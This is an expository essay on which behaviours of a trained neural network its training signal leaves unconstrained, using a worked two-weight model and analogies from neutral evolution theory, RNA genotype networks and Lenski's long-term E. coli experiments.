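# Which behaviours of a trained model are left unconstrained by its training signal

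## What selection tests and what it leaves open

A training signal is the score that determines how a machine-learning model changes during training. The score is computed on particular inputs and constrains what the model does on them, but it may not constrain what the model does on other inputs. Two models can therefore earn the same score and behave differently on the first unfamiliar input. Natural selection leaves a similar gap. It adapts a population to the predators, foods and winters that the population actually meets, and animals that do equally well in those conditions may do very unequally after the climate changes. Biologists have a long-standing theory of changes that make no difference to survival or reproduction, and it is a useful guide to which behaviours of a trained model the signal fixes, which vary freely, and which are shaped by something else.

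A neural network is a large formula that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights. A modern language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds in examples and computes the loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. It then calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The list of these rates of change is the gradient, and the method is called gradient descent. If each step uses only a small random batch of the examples, it is called stochastic gradient descent.

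Engineers usually first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then continue training it on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying right answers. A grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the update makes high-reward attempts more likely. "Training signal" covers both loss and reward. To check the result, engineers score the model on examples kept out of training. This held-out test detects a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But the test examples normally come from the same source as the training data, so a situation missing from the training data will usually be missing from the test as well.

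Whether training counts as selection is debatable. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection on a model's weights, but notes the objection that the gradient steers each change, whereas mutations are random. But Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that randomly mutating a network's weights, and using the loss to determine which mutations survive, is equivalent to gradient descent plus random noise when the mutations are small. This noise matters a good deal for untested behaviour.

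### Selection of and selection for

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, supplied the standard terms in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, which illustrates them with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as having four platforms with holes that are wide at the top and narrower further down. Balls of different sizes and colours start on the highest platform, and when the toy is shaken, only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls also happen to be green, but their colour does nothing to get them there. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls and selection *for* smallness.

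Sober (2008) writes in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that there is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait when the organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, tells the two apart by imagining the properties separated. In the toy sieve, a small ball of another colour would still have fallen through, and a large ball of the same colour as the balls that fell through would not. Luque objects that selection need not work like a sieve, since a faster-breeding type can take over an island on which nobody dies young. His replacement for the toy, in which balls copy themselves at different rates, keeps Sober's distinction. This makes it easier to apply the distinction to machine training,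 which usually revises a single model and filters out nothing.

The toy is an easy case because anyone can look at the holes. Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) that natural selection is a harder one. Every animal with a heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. If the two always go together, they claimed, natural selection cannot distinguish them, so it is untrue that there was selection for pumping and none for thumping. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that "selection for" is an ordinary causal claim that biologists can test. They could stop one heart from pumping but let it thump, muffle another that still pumps, and see how each animal fares. If two genes always occur together, they could knock out each one separately, then both.

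Sober has the stronger argument about causation. But he grants the point that matters for training, which is that when two traits are perfectly correlated, one is selected exactly when the other is. An experimenter can separate the heart's pumping from its thumping, but as long as the two occur together, selection changes their frequencies in exactly the same way.

Sometimes even the causal question is unclear. A leopard frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and where frogs evolved, enough of those were flies for the habit to be beneficial. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's visual system is for detecting flies, for detecting dark moving dots, or for something else, and Artiga concludes that Sober's distinction, properly applied, does not settle the matter. The frog will also snap at a pellet. If pellets were rare in its ancestors' ponds, selection had little opportunity to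 act on that behaviour.

### Two inputs that always agree

A model with two weights can reproduce the frog's situation. It receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first input records whether the thing ahead is a fly, and the second whether it is a dark moving dot. In every training example the two inputs are equal, and the right answer equals both of them. On an input (x, x) the model outputs (w₁ + w₂)x, so any of the infinitely many pairs of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives the right answer every time.

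Which pair does gradient descent find? Take the squared error at x = 1 as the loss:

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

L has the same slope, 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), with respect to w₁ and w₂. Every step therefore adds the same amount to both weights, so their difference, d = w₁ − w₂, never changes.

Suppose a run starts at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.1, so that d = 0.6. The sum is 0.4 and both slopes are −1.2. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.12, to 0.62 and 0.02. The next step adds 0.072 to each. The sum converges to 1, and the weights converge to 0.8 and 0.2.

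For the input (1, 0), a fly that does not look like a dark moving dot, the finished model outputs w₁. Since the weights sum to 1 and differ by d, this is (1 + d)/2, or 0.8. Another run, starting from weights of 0.1 and 0.5, has d = −0.4 and outputs 0.3. Both models reach zero loss and get a perfect score on any held-out test from the same source, because the two inputs are equal there too. Neither more data of the same kind nor longer training would distinguish them. Their outputs for (1, 0) differ only because their random initial weights were different.

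The same holds with more than two weights. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, prove that in any linear model with more weights than data points, gradient descent with suitable step sizes doesn't change the component of the weights that has no effect on the training outputs. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) extends the argument from squared error to a broad range of losses, using the fact that every update is a combination of the training inputs. Geometrically, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point, and *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) shows the same for stochastic gradient descent. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) shows that varying the starting weights alone can produce every model that fits the data.

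DeVore and colleagues warn that the argument does not carry over directly to real networks, which are not linear, though it is approximately valid for very wide ones. The two-weight model shows what can happen and why, but not how often it happens in practice.

Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, known as weight decay, and this changes the outcome. With a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), where λ is some small number, each weight also shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size. Subtract one weight's equation from the other's and the loss drops out, leaving d to shrink as e^(−λt), with t for training time. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, derived this for linear networks of any size. The answer to (1, 0) slides towards one half, whatever the start. (It ends a hair below, because the penalty also holds the sum slightly under 1.)

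The difference d shrinks slowly, however. With λ = 0.01, the sum covers half its remaining distance about every 0.17 units of time, while d takes 69 units to halve. If training stops when the loss levels off, nearly all of the starting difference remains.

The familiar kinds of noise do not change d. Random errors in the target answers push both weights equally; in Krogh and Hertz's equations, such noise acts only along directions that the training inputs span. The random choice of examples in stochastic gradient descent also leaves d unchanged, because the two inputs are equal in every example. Noise changes d only if it affects the two weights differently, as mutations do. Suppose each step also adds a separate random number to each weight, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The gradient keeps correcting the sum, which stays within about 0.02 of 1 most of the time, but it does not correct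 d. After 5,000 steps, the typical displacement of d is 1, enough to shift the answer to (1, 0) by 0.5 in either direction, and it keeps growing with the square root of the number of steps. Whitelam and colleagues recover plain gradient descent by averaging over many runs, which cancels out the mutations, but a deployed model is the result of a single run.

### What can happen to an untested trait

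A trait here is any measurable property of an organism's or a model's behaviour or internal working. The difference d is a trait that the signal does not test. As described earlier, it keeps its starting value under plain gradient descent, drifts under mutation-like noise, and shrinks under weight decay.

Training can also change an untested trait by changing a tested one. In the model with d = 0.6, the output for the input (1, 0) rose from 0.5 to 0.8 during training, although no training example contained that input. This output is half of (w₁ + w₂ + d), and training raised w₁ + w₂ from 0.4 to 1. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it is near a useful gene on the same chromosome.

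The remaining possibility is that the learning procedure determines which solution the model reaches. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, a procedure may tend to reach some rather than others, and this tendency is its inductive bias. If both weights start at zero, d is zero on every run, so the model always answers one half. For linear models in general, gradient descent starting from zero reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights (Belkin, 2021, *Fit without fear*).

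The seemingly fair equal split of credit between two indistinguishable inputs depends on their units. If x₂ is recorded in numbers ten times as large, the training examples become (x, 10x), the smallest weights that fit become 1/101 and 10/101, and the answer to (1, 0) drops from 0.5 to about 0.01. The model now depends almost entirely on x₂, the dark moving dot, although the task and the information in the data are the same as before.

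These fates can overlap. Weight decay, for instance, both erases the starting value and biases training towards small weights. Runs with quite different values of d can have the same training score, so we can't tell from the score alone which fate a trait has met. We need to know how the run started, what noise acted on it and what the procedure tends to produce.

### Neutral here or neutral everywhere

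Shifting d does not change the training loss, but it does change the model's answer to the input (1, 0). Such a change is conditionally neutral, meaning it makes no difference in the tested situations but alters behaviour in untested ones, so it poses a risk when the model meets new inputs. Other changes are neutral everywhere. If a model multiplies its input by one weight, u, and the result by another, v, then doubling u and halving v gives the same output on every possible input. No test of the model's outputs could detect this change, and it poses no risk on new inputs.

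Animals can also differ in this way. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* revisits a case from Sober's 1984 book in which type A is more vulnerable to disease and type B to predators, but at current rates of disease and predation the two survive equally well. Sober wanted to show that selection can act without any overall difference in fitness. The tie also depends on those rates. If the number of predators doubled, B would survive less well than A, even though neither type had changed.

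Training can also test a behaviour more or less strongly. Suppose one training example in a thousand is (1, 0), with 1 as the right answer. The only perfect fit is now w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Plain gradient descent eventually reaches it, but the pull on the difference d is about four thousand times weaker than the pull on the sum. If we add the earlier weight decay, with λ = 0.01, the decay is ten times stronger than the pull on d. The difference then settles near 0.09, where a perfect fit needs 1, and the model outputs about 0.54 for (1, 0), even though every training example with that input has 1 as its answer. This error adds roughly 0.0002 to the average loss.

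## Neutral drift and genotype networks in biology

In the 1960s biologists began to compare the same protein in different species. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene specifies the chain in the four-letter alphabet of DNA. The differences between species grew roughly in proportion to the time since their last common ancestor. Most biologists believed that hardly any mutations (copying errors in DNA) were neutral, so natural selection had presumably driven these changes. In 1968 the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that there were far too many changes for natural selection to have driven them.

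In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level*, Kimura averaged the rates of change in haemoglobin and two other proteins, and found that a chain of 100 amino acids changes in one place about every 28 million years. Such a chain takes up 300 letters of DNA, and a mammal's genome has about 4 billion. If the whole genome changed at this pace, a new letter would replace an old one throughout the species about every two years. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that selection typically replaces one version of a gene about every 300 generations. For selection to replace a version, the animals carrying it must die early or leave fewer offspring, and Kimura calculated that no mammal species could sustain the losses needed for a replacement every two years. Most of the replacements must therefore barely affect survival or reproduction.

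Extrapolating from three proteins to a whole genome was bold, and biologists have since learned that only 1–2% of a mammal's DNA codes for proteins. But the mathematics of what became the neutral theory of molecular evolution does not depend on the genome-wide estimate.

### The rate of neutral change

In a population of N animals, each animal has two copies of a gene, one from each parent. If each copy has a chance μ of a neutral mutation per generation, the population gains 2Nμ new mutations per generation on average. Most soon disappear because their few carriers happen to leave no offspring or to pass on the other copy. Occasionally one spreads until every animal has it on both copies, when geneticists call it fixed.

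Far enough in the future, every copy of the gene will descend from a single copy that exists today. If all the copies are equally good, each of the 2N has the same chance of being that ancestor, namely 1/2N. The number of new mutations per generation that eventually become fixed is therefore

2Nμ × 1/2N = μ

The rate of neutral substitution does not depend on population size, because a large population produces more neutral mutations than a small one, but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. Kimura later stressed that this rate is a long-run average, meaningful only over periods much longer than a single replacement takes. Manrubia and Cuesta (2010) note in *Neutral networks of genotypes* that the time a replacement takes grows in direct proportion to population size.

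What if a mutation is not quite neutral? Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, had already worked out its chances. If each copy of the mutation gives a small advantage s, where 0.001 means roughly one extra offspring per thousand, the probability that it becomes fixed is about

u = 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Dividing this by the neutral chance of 1/2N gives 4Ns / (1 − e^(−4Ns)), the factor by which selection changes that chance. With N = 10,000, a neutral mutation has a chance of 1 in 20,000. An advantage of 0.000001 raises that chance by only 2%, so the mutation behaves almost exactly like a neutral one. An advantage of 0.001 raises it about fortyfold, to 1 in 500, so the population still loses the mutation in nearly all cases.

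The formula also works for harmful mutations, where s is negative. At N = 10,000, a mutation with a disadvantage of 0.000025 has 58% of a neutral mutation's chance of becoming fixed. In a population ten times larger, the figure is less than 0.05%.

Tomoko Ohta, a colleague of Kimura's, built the nearly neutral theory on this dependence. She proposed that many mutations are slightly harmful, with effects close to one divided by the population size, so that their fate depends on both selection and chance. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* states the usual rule in terms of the product Nₑs, where s is the mutation's selection coefficient and Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. Selection determines a mutation's fate if the magnitude of this product is far above 10, and chance does if it is far below 1.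 Smaller populations should therefore accumulate more harmful changes. Whether a mutation is neutral depends on the strength of selection relative to the other forces acting on it. Similarly, in the two-weight model, the rare training example pulled the weights towards the right answer, but the pull from weight decay was stronger.

Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) point out a limit to Kimura's result. It works well for mutations that are neutral in every environment and alongside any other genes. But some mutations are neutral only alongside the genes with which they arose. These are also conditionally neutral, but the condition is the rest of the genome rather than the environment. Such a mutation can drift to fixation without any effect and then change what a later mutation does.

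### Many genotypes with the same phenotype

The genotype of an organism or a molecule is its genetic sequence, and the phenotype is the form or function that the sequence produces. In 1970 the biologist John Maynard Smith pictured all possible proteins as points in a space, where neighbours differ by one amino acid. He compared evolution to a word game in which the player changes one letter at a time: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Every step has to be a real word, just as every intermediate protein has to work. He argued that evolution by natural selection is possible only if working proteins form connected networks in this space.

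Nobody could check this for real proteins at the time. In the 1990s Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and colleagues turned to RNA, a simpler molecule whose shape a computer program can predict. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, written G, C, A and U. The chain folds back on itself as some of its units pair up, and the program finds the pattern of pairs with the lowest predicted energy, called the secondary structure. This structure largely determines what the molecule does, so it serves as the phenotype.

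Very many sequences fold into each shape. There are about 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of 20 letters, and Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, count only 11,219 shapes for them, an average of nearly 100 million sequences per shape. Longer molecules have far more room for variation. Manrubia and Cuesta give about 10²⁸ sequences that are compatible with the shape of transfer RNA, a molecule of 76 letters that cells use to build proteins. (Compatible means that the right letters could pair up; some of these sequences would prefer another shape.)

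A genotype network is a set of genotypes that share a phenotype, such as a molecule's shape, and are connected by single mutations. Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues (2018) report in their review, *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces*, that the networks of common phenotypes extend across the whole space of sequences, so two sequences with the same shape can differ as much as two picked at random. Models of protein folding, gene regulation and metabolism give much the same result. In the metabolic models, the genotype is a list of chemical reactions and the phenotype is the set of foods on which the organism can live.

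A population's sequences can thus change a great deal without changing its phenotype, but the phenotypes one mutation away change as they do. An RNA sequence of 20 letters has 60 neighbours, since each letter can change into three others, so at most 60 new shapes are one mutation away. Schaper and Louis examined one network of about 460 million sequences that all fold into the same shape. The neighbours of these sequences include 8,638 other shapes, more than three quarters of all that exist at this length. Two molecules on this network may perform their current function equally well and yet have quite different shapes one mutation away.

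The phenotype a genotype produces also depends on the environment, as Aguirre and colleagues emphasise, so genotypes that form a single network today may belong to several after conditions change. Biologists call such hidden differences between genotypes cryptic variation, and have looked for them in laboratory experiments.

### Drift towards mutation-tolerant genotypes

In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen showed that a large population drifting over a network of equally fit genotypes concentrates on those with many neighbours on the network, rather than spreading evenly. They assumed that genotypes off the network are much less fit. A genotype with few neighbours on the network therefore has more defective offspring, so its line tends to shrink even though it is as fit as the others on the network.

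The smallest network that shows the effect is a path of three genotypes, A–B–C. A and C each have one neighbour on the network and B has two, which makes the plain average 4/3, or about 1.33. In a large population that has settled down, the share of each genotype, multiplied by some constant d, equals the combined share of its neighbours. The constant d is also the average number of on-network neighbours per individual. Write a for the share of A, which C must have too by symmetry, and b for the share of B. Then

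d × a = b and d × b = 2a

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d² = 2, so d is √2, or about 1.41. B has 41% of the population instead of a third.

The same calculation works for a network of any size. A table can represent the network, with the genotypes listed along both sides, a 1 wherever two of them are neighbours and a 0 everywhere else. The average number of neighbours in the settled population is the table's largest eigenvalue, or spectral radius. This value depends only on the layout of the network, not on the mutation rate or the exact fitness of the genotypes outside it, as long as the population is large enough and those genotypes have low enough fitness.

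Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated RNA molecules of 18 letters, which had to fold into a target shape to reproduce quickly. They could list all 51,028 sequences in the network. On average, 12.0 of a sequence's 54 possible neighbours are also on the network, and the theory predicted that the population's average would reach 15.7. It did, whether the population started from a sequence with many such neighbours or few. The molecules became 31% more tolerant of mutations than they would have been if spread evenly over the network, although the fitness score did not include mutation tolerance.

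Genotypes with the same phenotype need not be connected. A G–C pair cannot become a C–G pair through single mutations without breaking on the way. The sequences compatible with the target shape therefore fall into 64 separate sets, and the set that van Nimwegen and colleagues analysed contained two separate networks.

The effect disappears in a very small population. If the population size times the mutation rate is far below 1, all the individuals share one genotype nearly all the time, and mutants appear one at a time. Mutants off the network soon die out, but one on the network occasionally takes over, which moves the population by one step. A population moving this way spends equal time at every genotype on the network. In the RNA simulations, the full effect appeared only when population size times mutation rate reached about 500. Training that revises a single model has no population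 of competing lines, so if it also favours tolerant solutions, it must do so for a different reason.

Sexual reproduction can concentrate a population in the tolerant parts of its network, according to *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008). In *Evolution on neutral networks accelerates the ticking rate of the molecular clock*, Manrubia and Cuesta (2013) found that a population with only one genotype at a time becomes less likely to leave its network the longer it stays there, an effect they call phenotypic entrapment. Tolerant genotypes tend to be next to other tolerant ones, so a population that has stayed on its network for a long time has probably wandered into a tolerant region.

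Kimura's picture of a steady molecular clock changes if some genotypes tolerate more mutations than others. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) notes that the standard theory assumes a constant share of mutations are neutral. If that were true, the number of neutral changes in a given period would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. In real proteins, the variance is almost always larger than the mean. Manrubia and Cuesta show that uneven tolerance of mutations can produce this excess, though biologists have also attributed it to bursts of selection.

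### Robustness and new phenotypes

In 2008 the evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner argued that robustness, or tolerance of mutations, limits the new phenotypes a single genotype can reach but helps a population with a robust phenotype reach more of them. The more of a genotype's neighbours share its phenotype, the fewer have a different one. But a robust phenotype typically has a large genotype network, and a population can spread far across it by neutral mutations. Because the neighbours differ from place to place on the network, the population as a whole comes within one mutation of many more new phenotypes. In the RNA calculations of Schaper and Louis, too, shapes with larger networks generally have more other shapes next to them.

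The argument requires the population to move across the network. Neighbouring RNA sequences tend to have similar shapes among their own neighbours, so one neutral step reveals little new, and Schaper and Louis found that their simulated populations discovered new shapes more slowly than a theory without this similarity predicted. Entrapment also hinders innovation. A large network makes many phenotypes accessible in principle, but how many a population finds depends on its size, its mutation rate and the time it has.

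### Common phenotypes appear first

Selection can act on a phenotype only after some mutation has produced it. Many models in population genetics calculate the rate of evolution by multiplying the rate at which mutations of some kind arise by the chance that each becomes fixed. McCandlish and Stoltzfus trace the history of these models in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*. In such a model, a phenotype can be likely to evolve because it is fit or because mutations produce it often.

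Schaper and Louis measured how much the second factor can matter. Let φ be the probability that a random mutation, somewhere on the population's present network, produces a particular new phenotype. For a diverse population of N individuals, with sequences of length L and a mutation rate μ per letter, the median time until that phenotype first appears is

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

Halving φ doubles the wait. φ is roughly proportional to the share of all sequences that have the phenotype, and this share differs enormously between phenotypes.

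In their simulations of 20-letter RNA, the most common new shapes appeared after about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes that were one mutation away from the network had still not appeared. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take over 10¹³ generations, ten orders of magnitude longer than the common ones needed. (A few shapes never appeared although they were common overall, because the starting network had no link to them.)

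Schaper and Louis then tested whether a common shape could outcompete a rarer but fitter one. A population of 1,000 molecules, each 12 letters long, started on a network of 1,932 sequences. Two new shapes were fitter than the original. Mutations produced the common one with probability 0.067 and the rare one with probability 0.0015, about 45 times less often. The common shape had a fitness advantage of 0.002, and Schaper and Louis varied the advantage of the rare one. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter.

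By the product rule, the rare shape would need roughly 45 times the advantage to have an even chance. The true bias can be even larger. When mutations are scarce, the population stays at one sequence for a long time, and if the common shape is next to that sequence, it arises many times in quick succession and has more chances to spread. Schaper and Louis call the overall effect, in which the fitter shape may lose because it never arises, the "arrival of the frequent". It is distinct from the drift towards robust genotypes, which concerns where a population settles after exploring its network.

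Their fitness values were invented, and real RNA molecules have to do more than fold into the right pattern of base pairs. But the imbalance between common and rare phenotypes appears in every kind of model they cite, and it is so large that a more realistic model would be unlikely to remove it. So a trait may be widespread because many genotypes produce it and selection does not eliminate it. Mathematics and experiments are needed to determine whether neural networks have a comparable bias towards simple functions that many settings of the weights compute.

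### How much change is neutral?

Biologists have argued about the neutral theory since 1968. *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* divides it into three claims: nearly all new mutations are either neutral or strongly harmful, most fixed differences between species are neutral, and selection on one gene has a negligible effect on neutral variants nearby on the same chromosome.

The theory is compatible with most new mutations being harmful, even when the record of past change is largely neutral. *Systematic Mapping of Protein Mutational Space by Prolonged Drift* reports an experiment on a drifting protein in which about 67% of the possible single-letter mutations that change an amino acid were harmful. Selection removed most of these during the experiment, and harmful mutations fell from about 15% of the total in the third generation to about 3% in the seventeenth.

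Selectionists have had more success against the claim about fixed differences. In 2002 Nick Smith and Adam Eyre-Walker estimated that natural selection had fixed 45% of the amino-acid differences between two species of fruit fly. Others argue that many mutations spread by hitchhiking. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* replies that hitchhiking does not make a mutation less neutral. Widespread hitchhiking would also lower the effective population size, and by Ohta's condition more of the slightly harmful mutations would escape selection.

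The newest challenge comes from Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*. They used experiments that measure how well cells grow with each of thousands of variants of a gene. According to the referees' reports in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), they estimated that around 1% of mutations that change an amino acid are beneficial. By Kimura's formula, even this small share can produce most of the changes that become fixed in a large population. Suppose that 1% of mutations have an advantage of 0.001 and the rest are neutral. With N = 10,000, the beneficial ones make up 29% of the changes that become fixed. With N = 2.5 million, which is small for a microbe, they make up 99%.

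Comparisons between species do not show this many beneficial changes. Song and colleagues attribute this to changes in the environment. A beneficial mutation starts to spread, but the environment changes and makes it harmful before it becomes fixed. Over long periods, mainly neutral mutations become fixed, although selection has been strong throughout. To test this, they grew yeast for 800 generations and found fewer beneficial changes in a changing environment than in constant ones.

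The referees disagreed about how much this proves. One objected that the main data set left out essential genes, where many mutations are lethal, and so exaggerated the share of beneficial ones. The same referee suspected that a slightly stricter threshold for "beneficial" might bring the share back within the neutral theory's range. Another wrote that the neutral theory was no longer generally accepted, and a third wrote that the manuscript had made a straw man of it. SciTechDaily reports that Jianzhi Zhang, who led the work, acknowledged another limitation, which is that all the data come from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*.

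The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric implies. Geneticists still assume neutrality by default, as Nautilus' *How Neutral Theory Altered Ideas About Biodiversity* describes, and anyone who claims that selection favoured a variant has to rule out drift first. Even in the model of Song and colleagues, most of the lasting change is neutral, but they dispute that a neutral-looking record shows that selection was absent.

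Nearly all of this evidence concerns DNA and proteins. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* reports that the extent to which neutral evolution shapes visible traits is still poorly understood. Counting neutral mutations does not settle the question, because many of them change nothing in any environment.

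## Experiments on organisms and molecules selected for one function

Biologists can select for one function over many generations and then measure how much unselected traits vary. Bacteria suit these experiments because they reproduce within hours and survive freezing. An experimenter can run identical populations side by side and later compare them with their thawed ancestor.

### Twelve populations on one sugar

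In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. They differed only in a harmless marker that affects colony colour, which lets experimenters tell two competitors apart. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where glucose is the only food the ancestor can use. After 2,000 generations, fitness had risen by about 35% in each population, and any two populations differed in fitness by only about 3% on average.

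To test whether the populations had all improved in the same way, Travisano (1993), in *Adaptation and Divergence in Experimental Populations of the Bacterium Escherichia coli*, took one clone from each and made it compete with the ancestor on glucose, and then on maltose and lactose, two sugars that the populations had not encountered during the experiment. Maltose is informative because it consists of two joined glucose molecules, and a cell breaks it down in much the same way as glucose but takes it in by a different route. A population that had become better at processing glucose should therefore also do better on maltose, but one that had become better at absorbing glucose need not.

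Travisano measured an evolved line's advantage as r, the natural logarithm of its growth factor over a day minus the natural logarithm of the ancestor's. One day of competition multiplies the ratio of evolved to ancestral cells by e^r.

| Sugar | Mean r of the twelve lines | Variance among lines | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (selected) | 1.32 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Maltose (novel) | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
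| Lactose (novel) | 1.86 | 4.58 | 2.14 |

On glucose, the ratio of each line to the ancestor rose 3.0- to 4.4-fold a day, and measurement error alone could explain the differences between lines. On maltose, the best line's ratio rose 2.6-fold, while the worst line's fell to a fifth of its starting value. The variance on maltose is about 130 times the variance on glucose, but that multiple is unreliable because the glucose variance is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even with the highest plausible variance for glucose and the lowest for the other sugars, the spread is almost nine times larger on maltose and over seventy times larger on lactose.

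A line's result on glucose did not predict its result on maltose (rank correlation 0.09). Results on maltose and lactose were correlated (0.67), so measuring one trait that was not under selection gave some information about another. Travisano later tested the lines on twelve nutrients and sorted them into at least six groups, which had apparently improved their glucose uptake in different ways.

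Since the lines shared an ancestor and an environment, their differences must come from chance in which mutations arose in each population and which of those survived. The lines diverged by adapting fast through a small number of beneficial mutations, rather than by neutral drift. Mutations that were about equally good on glucose had different side effects on other sugars. Engineers can run the same kind of comparison by repeating a training run with different random choices.

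The amount of hidden divergence also depends on the function under selection. Travisano evolved twelve more populations on maltose from the same ancestor, and these did not diverge when tested on glucose. He also took three populations from each glucose line and grew all thirty-six on maltose for 1,000 generations. By the end, adaptation to maltose accounted for almost five times as much of their fitness on maltose as their ancestry did. Most of the inherited differences disappeared once the populations were selected for growth on maltose.

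Even the direction of a side effect can differ between experiments. On average, Travisano's glucose lines improved on lactose, though very unevenly. *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments* reports a later experiment in which all six glucose-evolved populations lost fitness on lactose.

### Why unused functions decay

An organism may lose a function it no longer uses for either of two reasons. In a trade-off, which geneticists call antagonistic pleiotropy, a mutation that helps in the current environment damages the unused function. In mutation accumulation, the damage comes from other mutations that have no effect on fitness in the current environment. Losses from trade-offs should come early, while adaptation is fast, and should be similar in all lines. Losses from mutation accumulation should build up steadily, differ from line to line, and come faster where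 the mutation rate is higher.

Lenski's populations made a direct test possible. By generation 8,500, three of them had acquired defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, used plates with 95 wells, each containing a different food and a dye that changes colour when cells respire. Sixty-four of the foods gave usable results. The populations as a group had become worse at using nine of them by generation 2,000 and sixteen by generation 10,000, and the number was still sixteen at generation 20,000.

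Cooper also estimated how much mutation accumulation to expect. *E. coli* acquires about 0.0025 mutations per genome per generation. Kimura showed that neutral mutations become fixed at the rate they arise, so an ordinary line should fix about 25 in 10,000 generations. Only about one of these would visibly affect a function the plates measure. The three high-mutation lines should have fixed roughly 15, 70 and 76 such mutations, depending on when their DNA repair had failed. Yet these lines had not lost significantly more functions than the others, even after 20,000 generations. Cooper concluded that trade-offs were the main cause of the losses.

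Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that the plates were a poor measure of growth. The plate readings explained only 18% of the variation in actual growth rates. When Leiby and Marx repeated the test, the evolved bacteria appeared to have got worse on glucose, although their fitness on it had risen by about 70%. The bacteria had apparently become worse at changing the colour of the dye, whatever the food.

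Leiby and Marx measured growth directly, in shaken cultures like those of the original experiment. They counted the combinations of line and food in which the line grew faster or slower than the ancestor.

| Generation | Lines | Faster | Slower | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | High mutation rate | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| 20,000 | Ordinary mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 50,000 | High mutation rate | 39 | 115 | 75% |
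| 50,000 | Ordinary mutation rate | 80 | 52 | 39% |

At 20,000 generations, gains outnumbered losses even though the plates had shown widespread losses on most of the foods. By 50,000 generations, the high-mutation lines had declined on most foods, while the ordinary lines still had more gains than losses. This is good evidence that mutation accumulation caused most of the later decay. The effect of temperature also suggests this, because many random mutations make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins often work better when cooler. In 35 of the 61 cases where a high-mutation line could no longer grow on a food at 37°C, it could grow on that food at 30°C. The same was true in 6 of 23 cases for the ordinary lines.

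Trade-offs still explain some of the losses. All twelve populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Cooper traced this to deletions that occur unusually often because a mobile piece of DNA sits next to the relevant genes. The deletions also give a small advantage on glucose, and they probably spread partly by hitchhiking with more beneficial mutations. Frequent mutation, direct selection and hitchhiking all favoured the loss, so its occurrence in all twelve populations does not show which was responsible.

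The bacteria also became worse at growing in extreme heat and cold. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001) measured growth directly in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, which avoids the problem with the dye. Most of the change came early, and the high-mutation lines fared no worse than the others, which again suggests trade-offs. Cooper (2014) wrote in *The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on the work of Leiby and Marx, that most changes earlier in the experiment were side effects of selection, and that some of them broadened the conditions in which the bacteria could grow.

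The bacteria improved on foods that nobody had given them, perhaps because some mutations help with several foods at once or with life in a laboratory flask generally. But some of the "unused" foods were probably present, so selection was acting on functions that the experimenters thought it did not affect. *E. coli* releases acetate as it grows, and the most consistent improvement at 20,000 generations was on acetate. Dead cells also leak nutrients.

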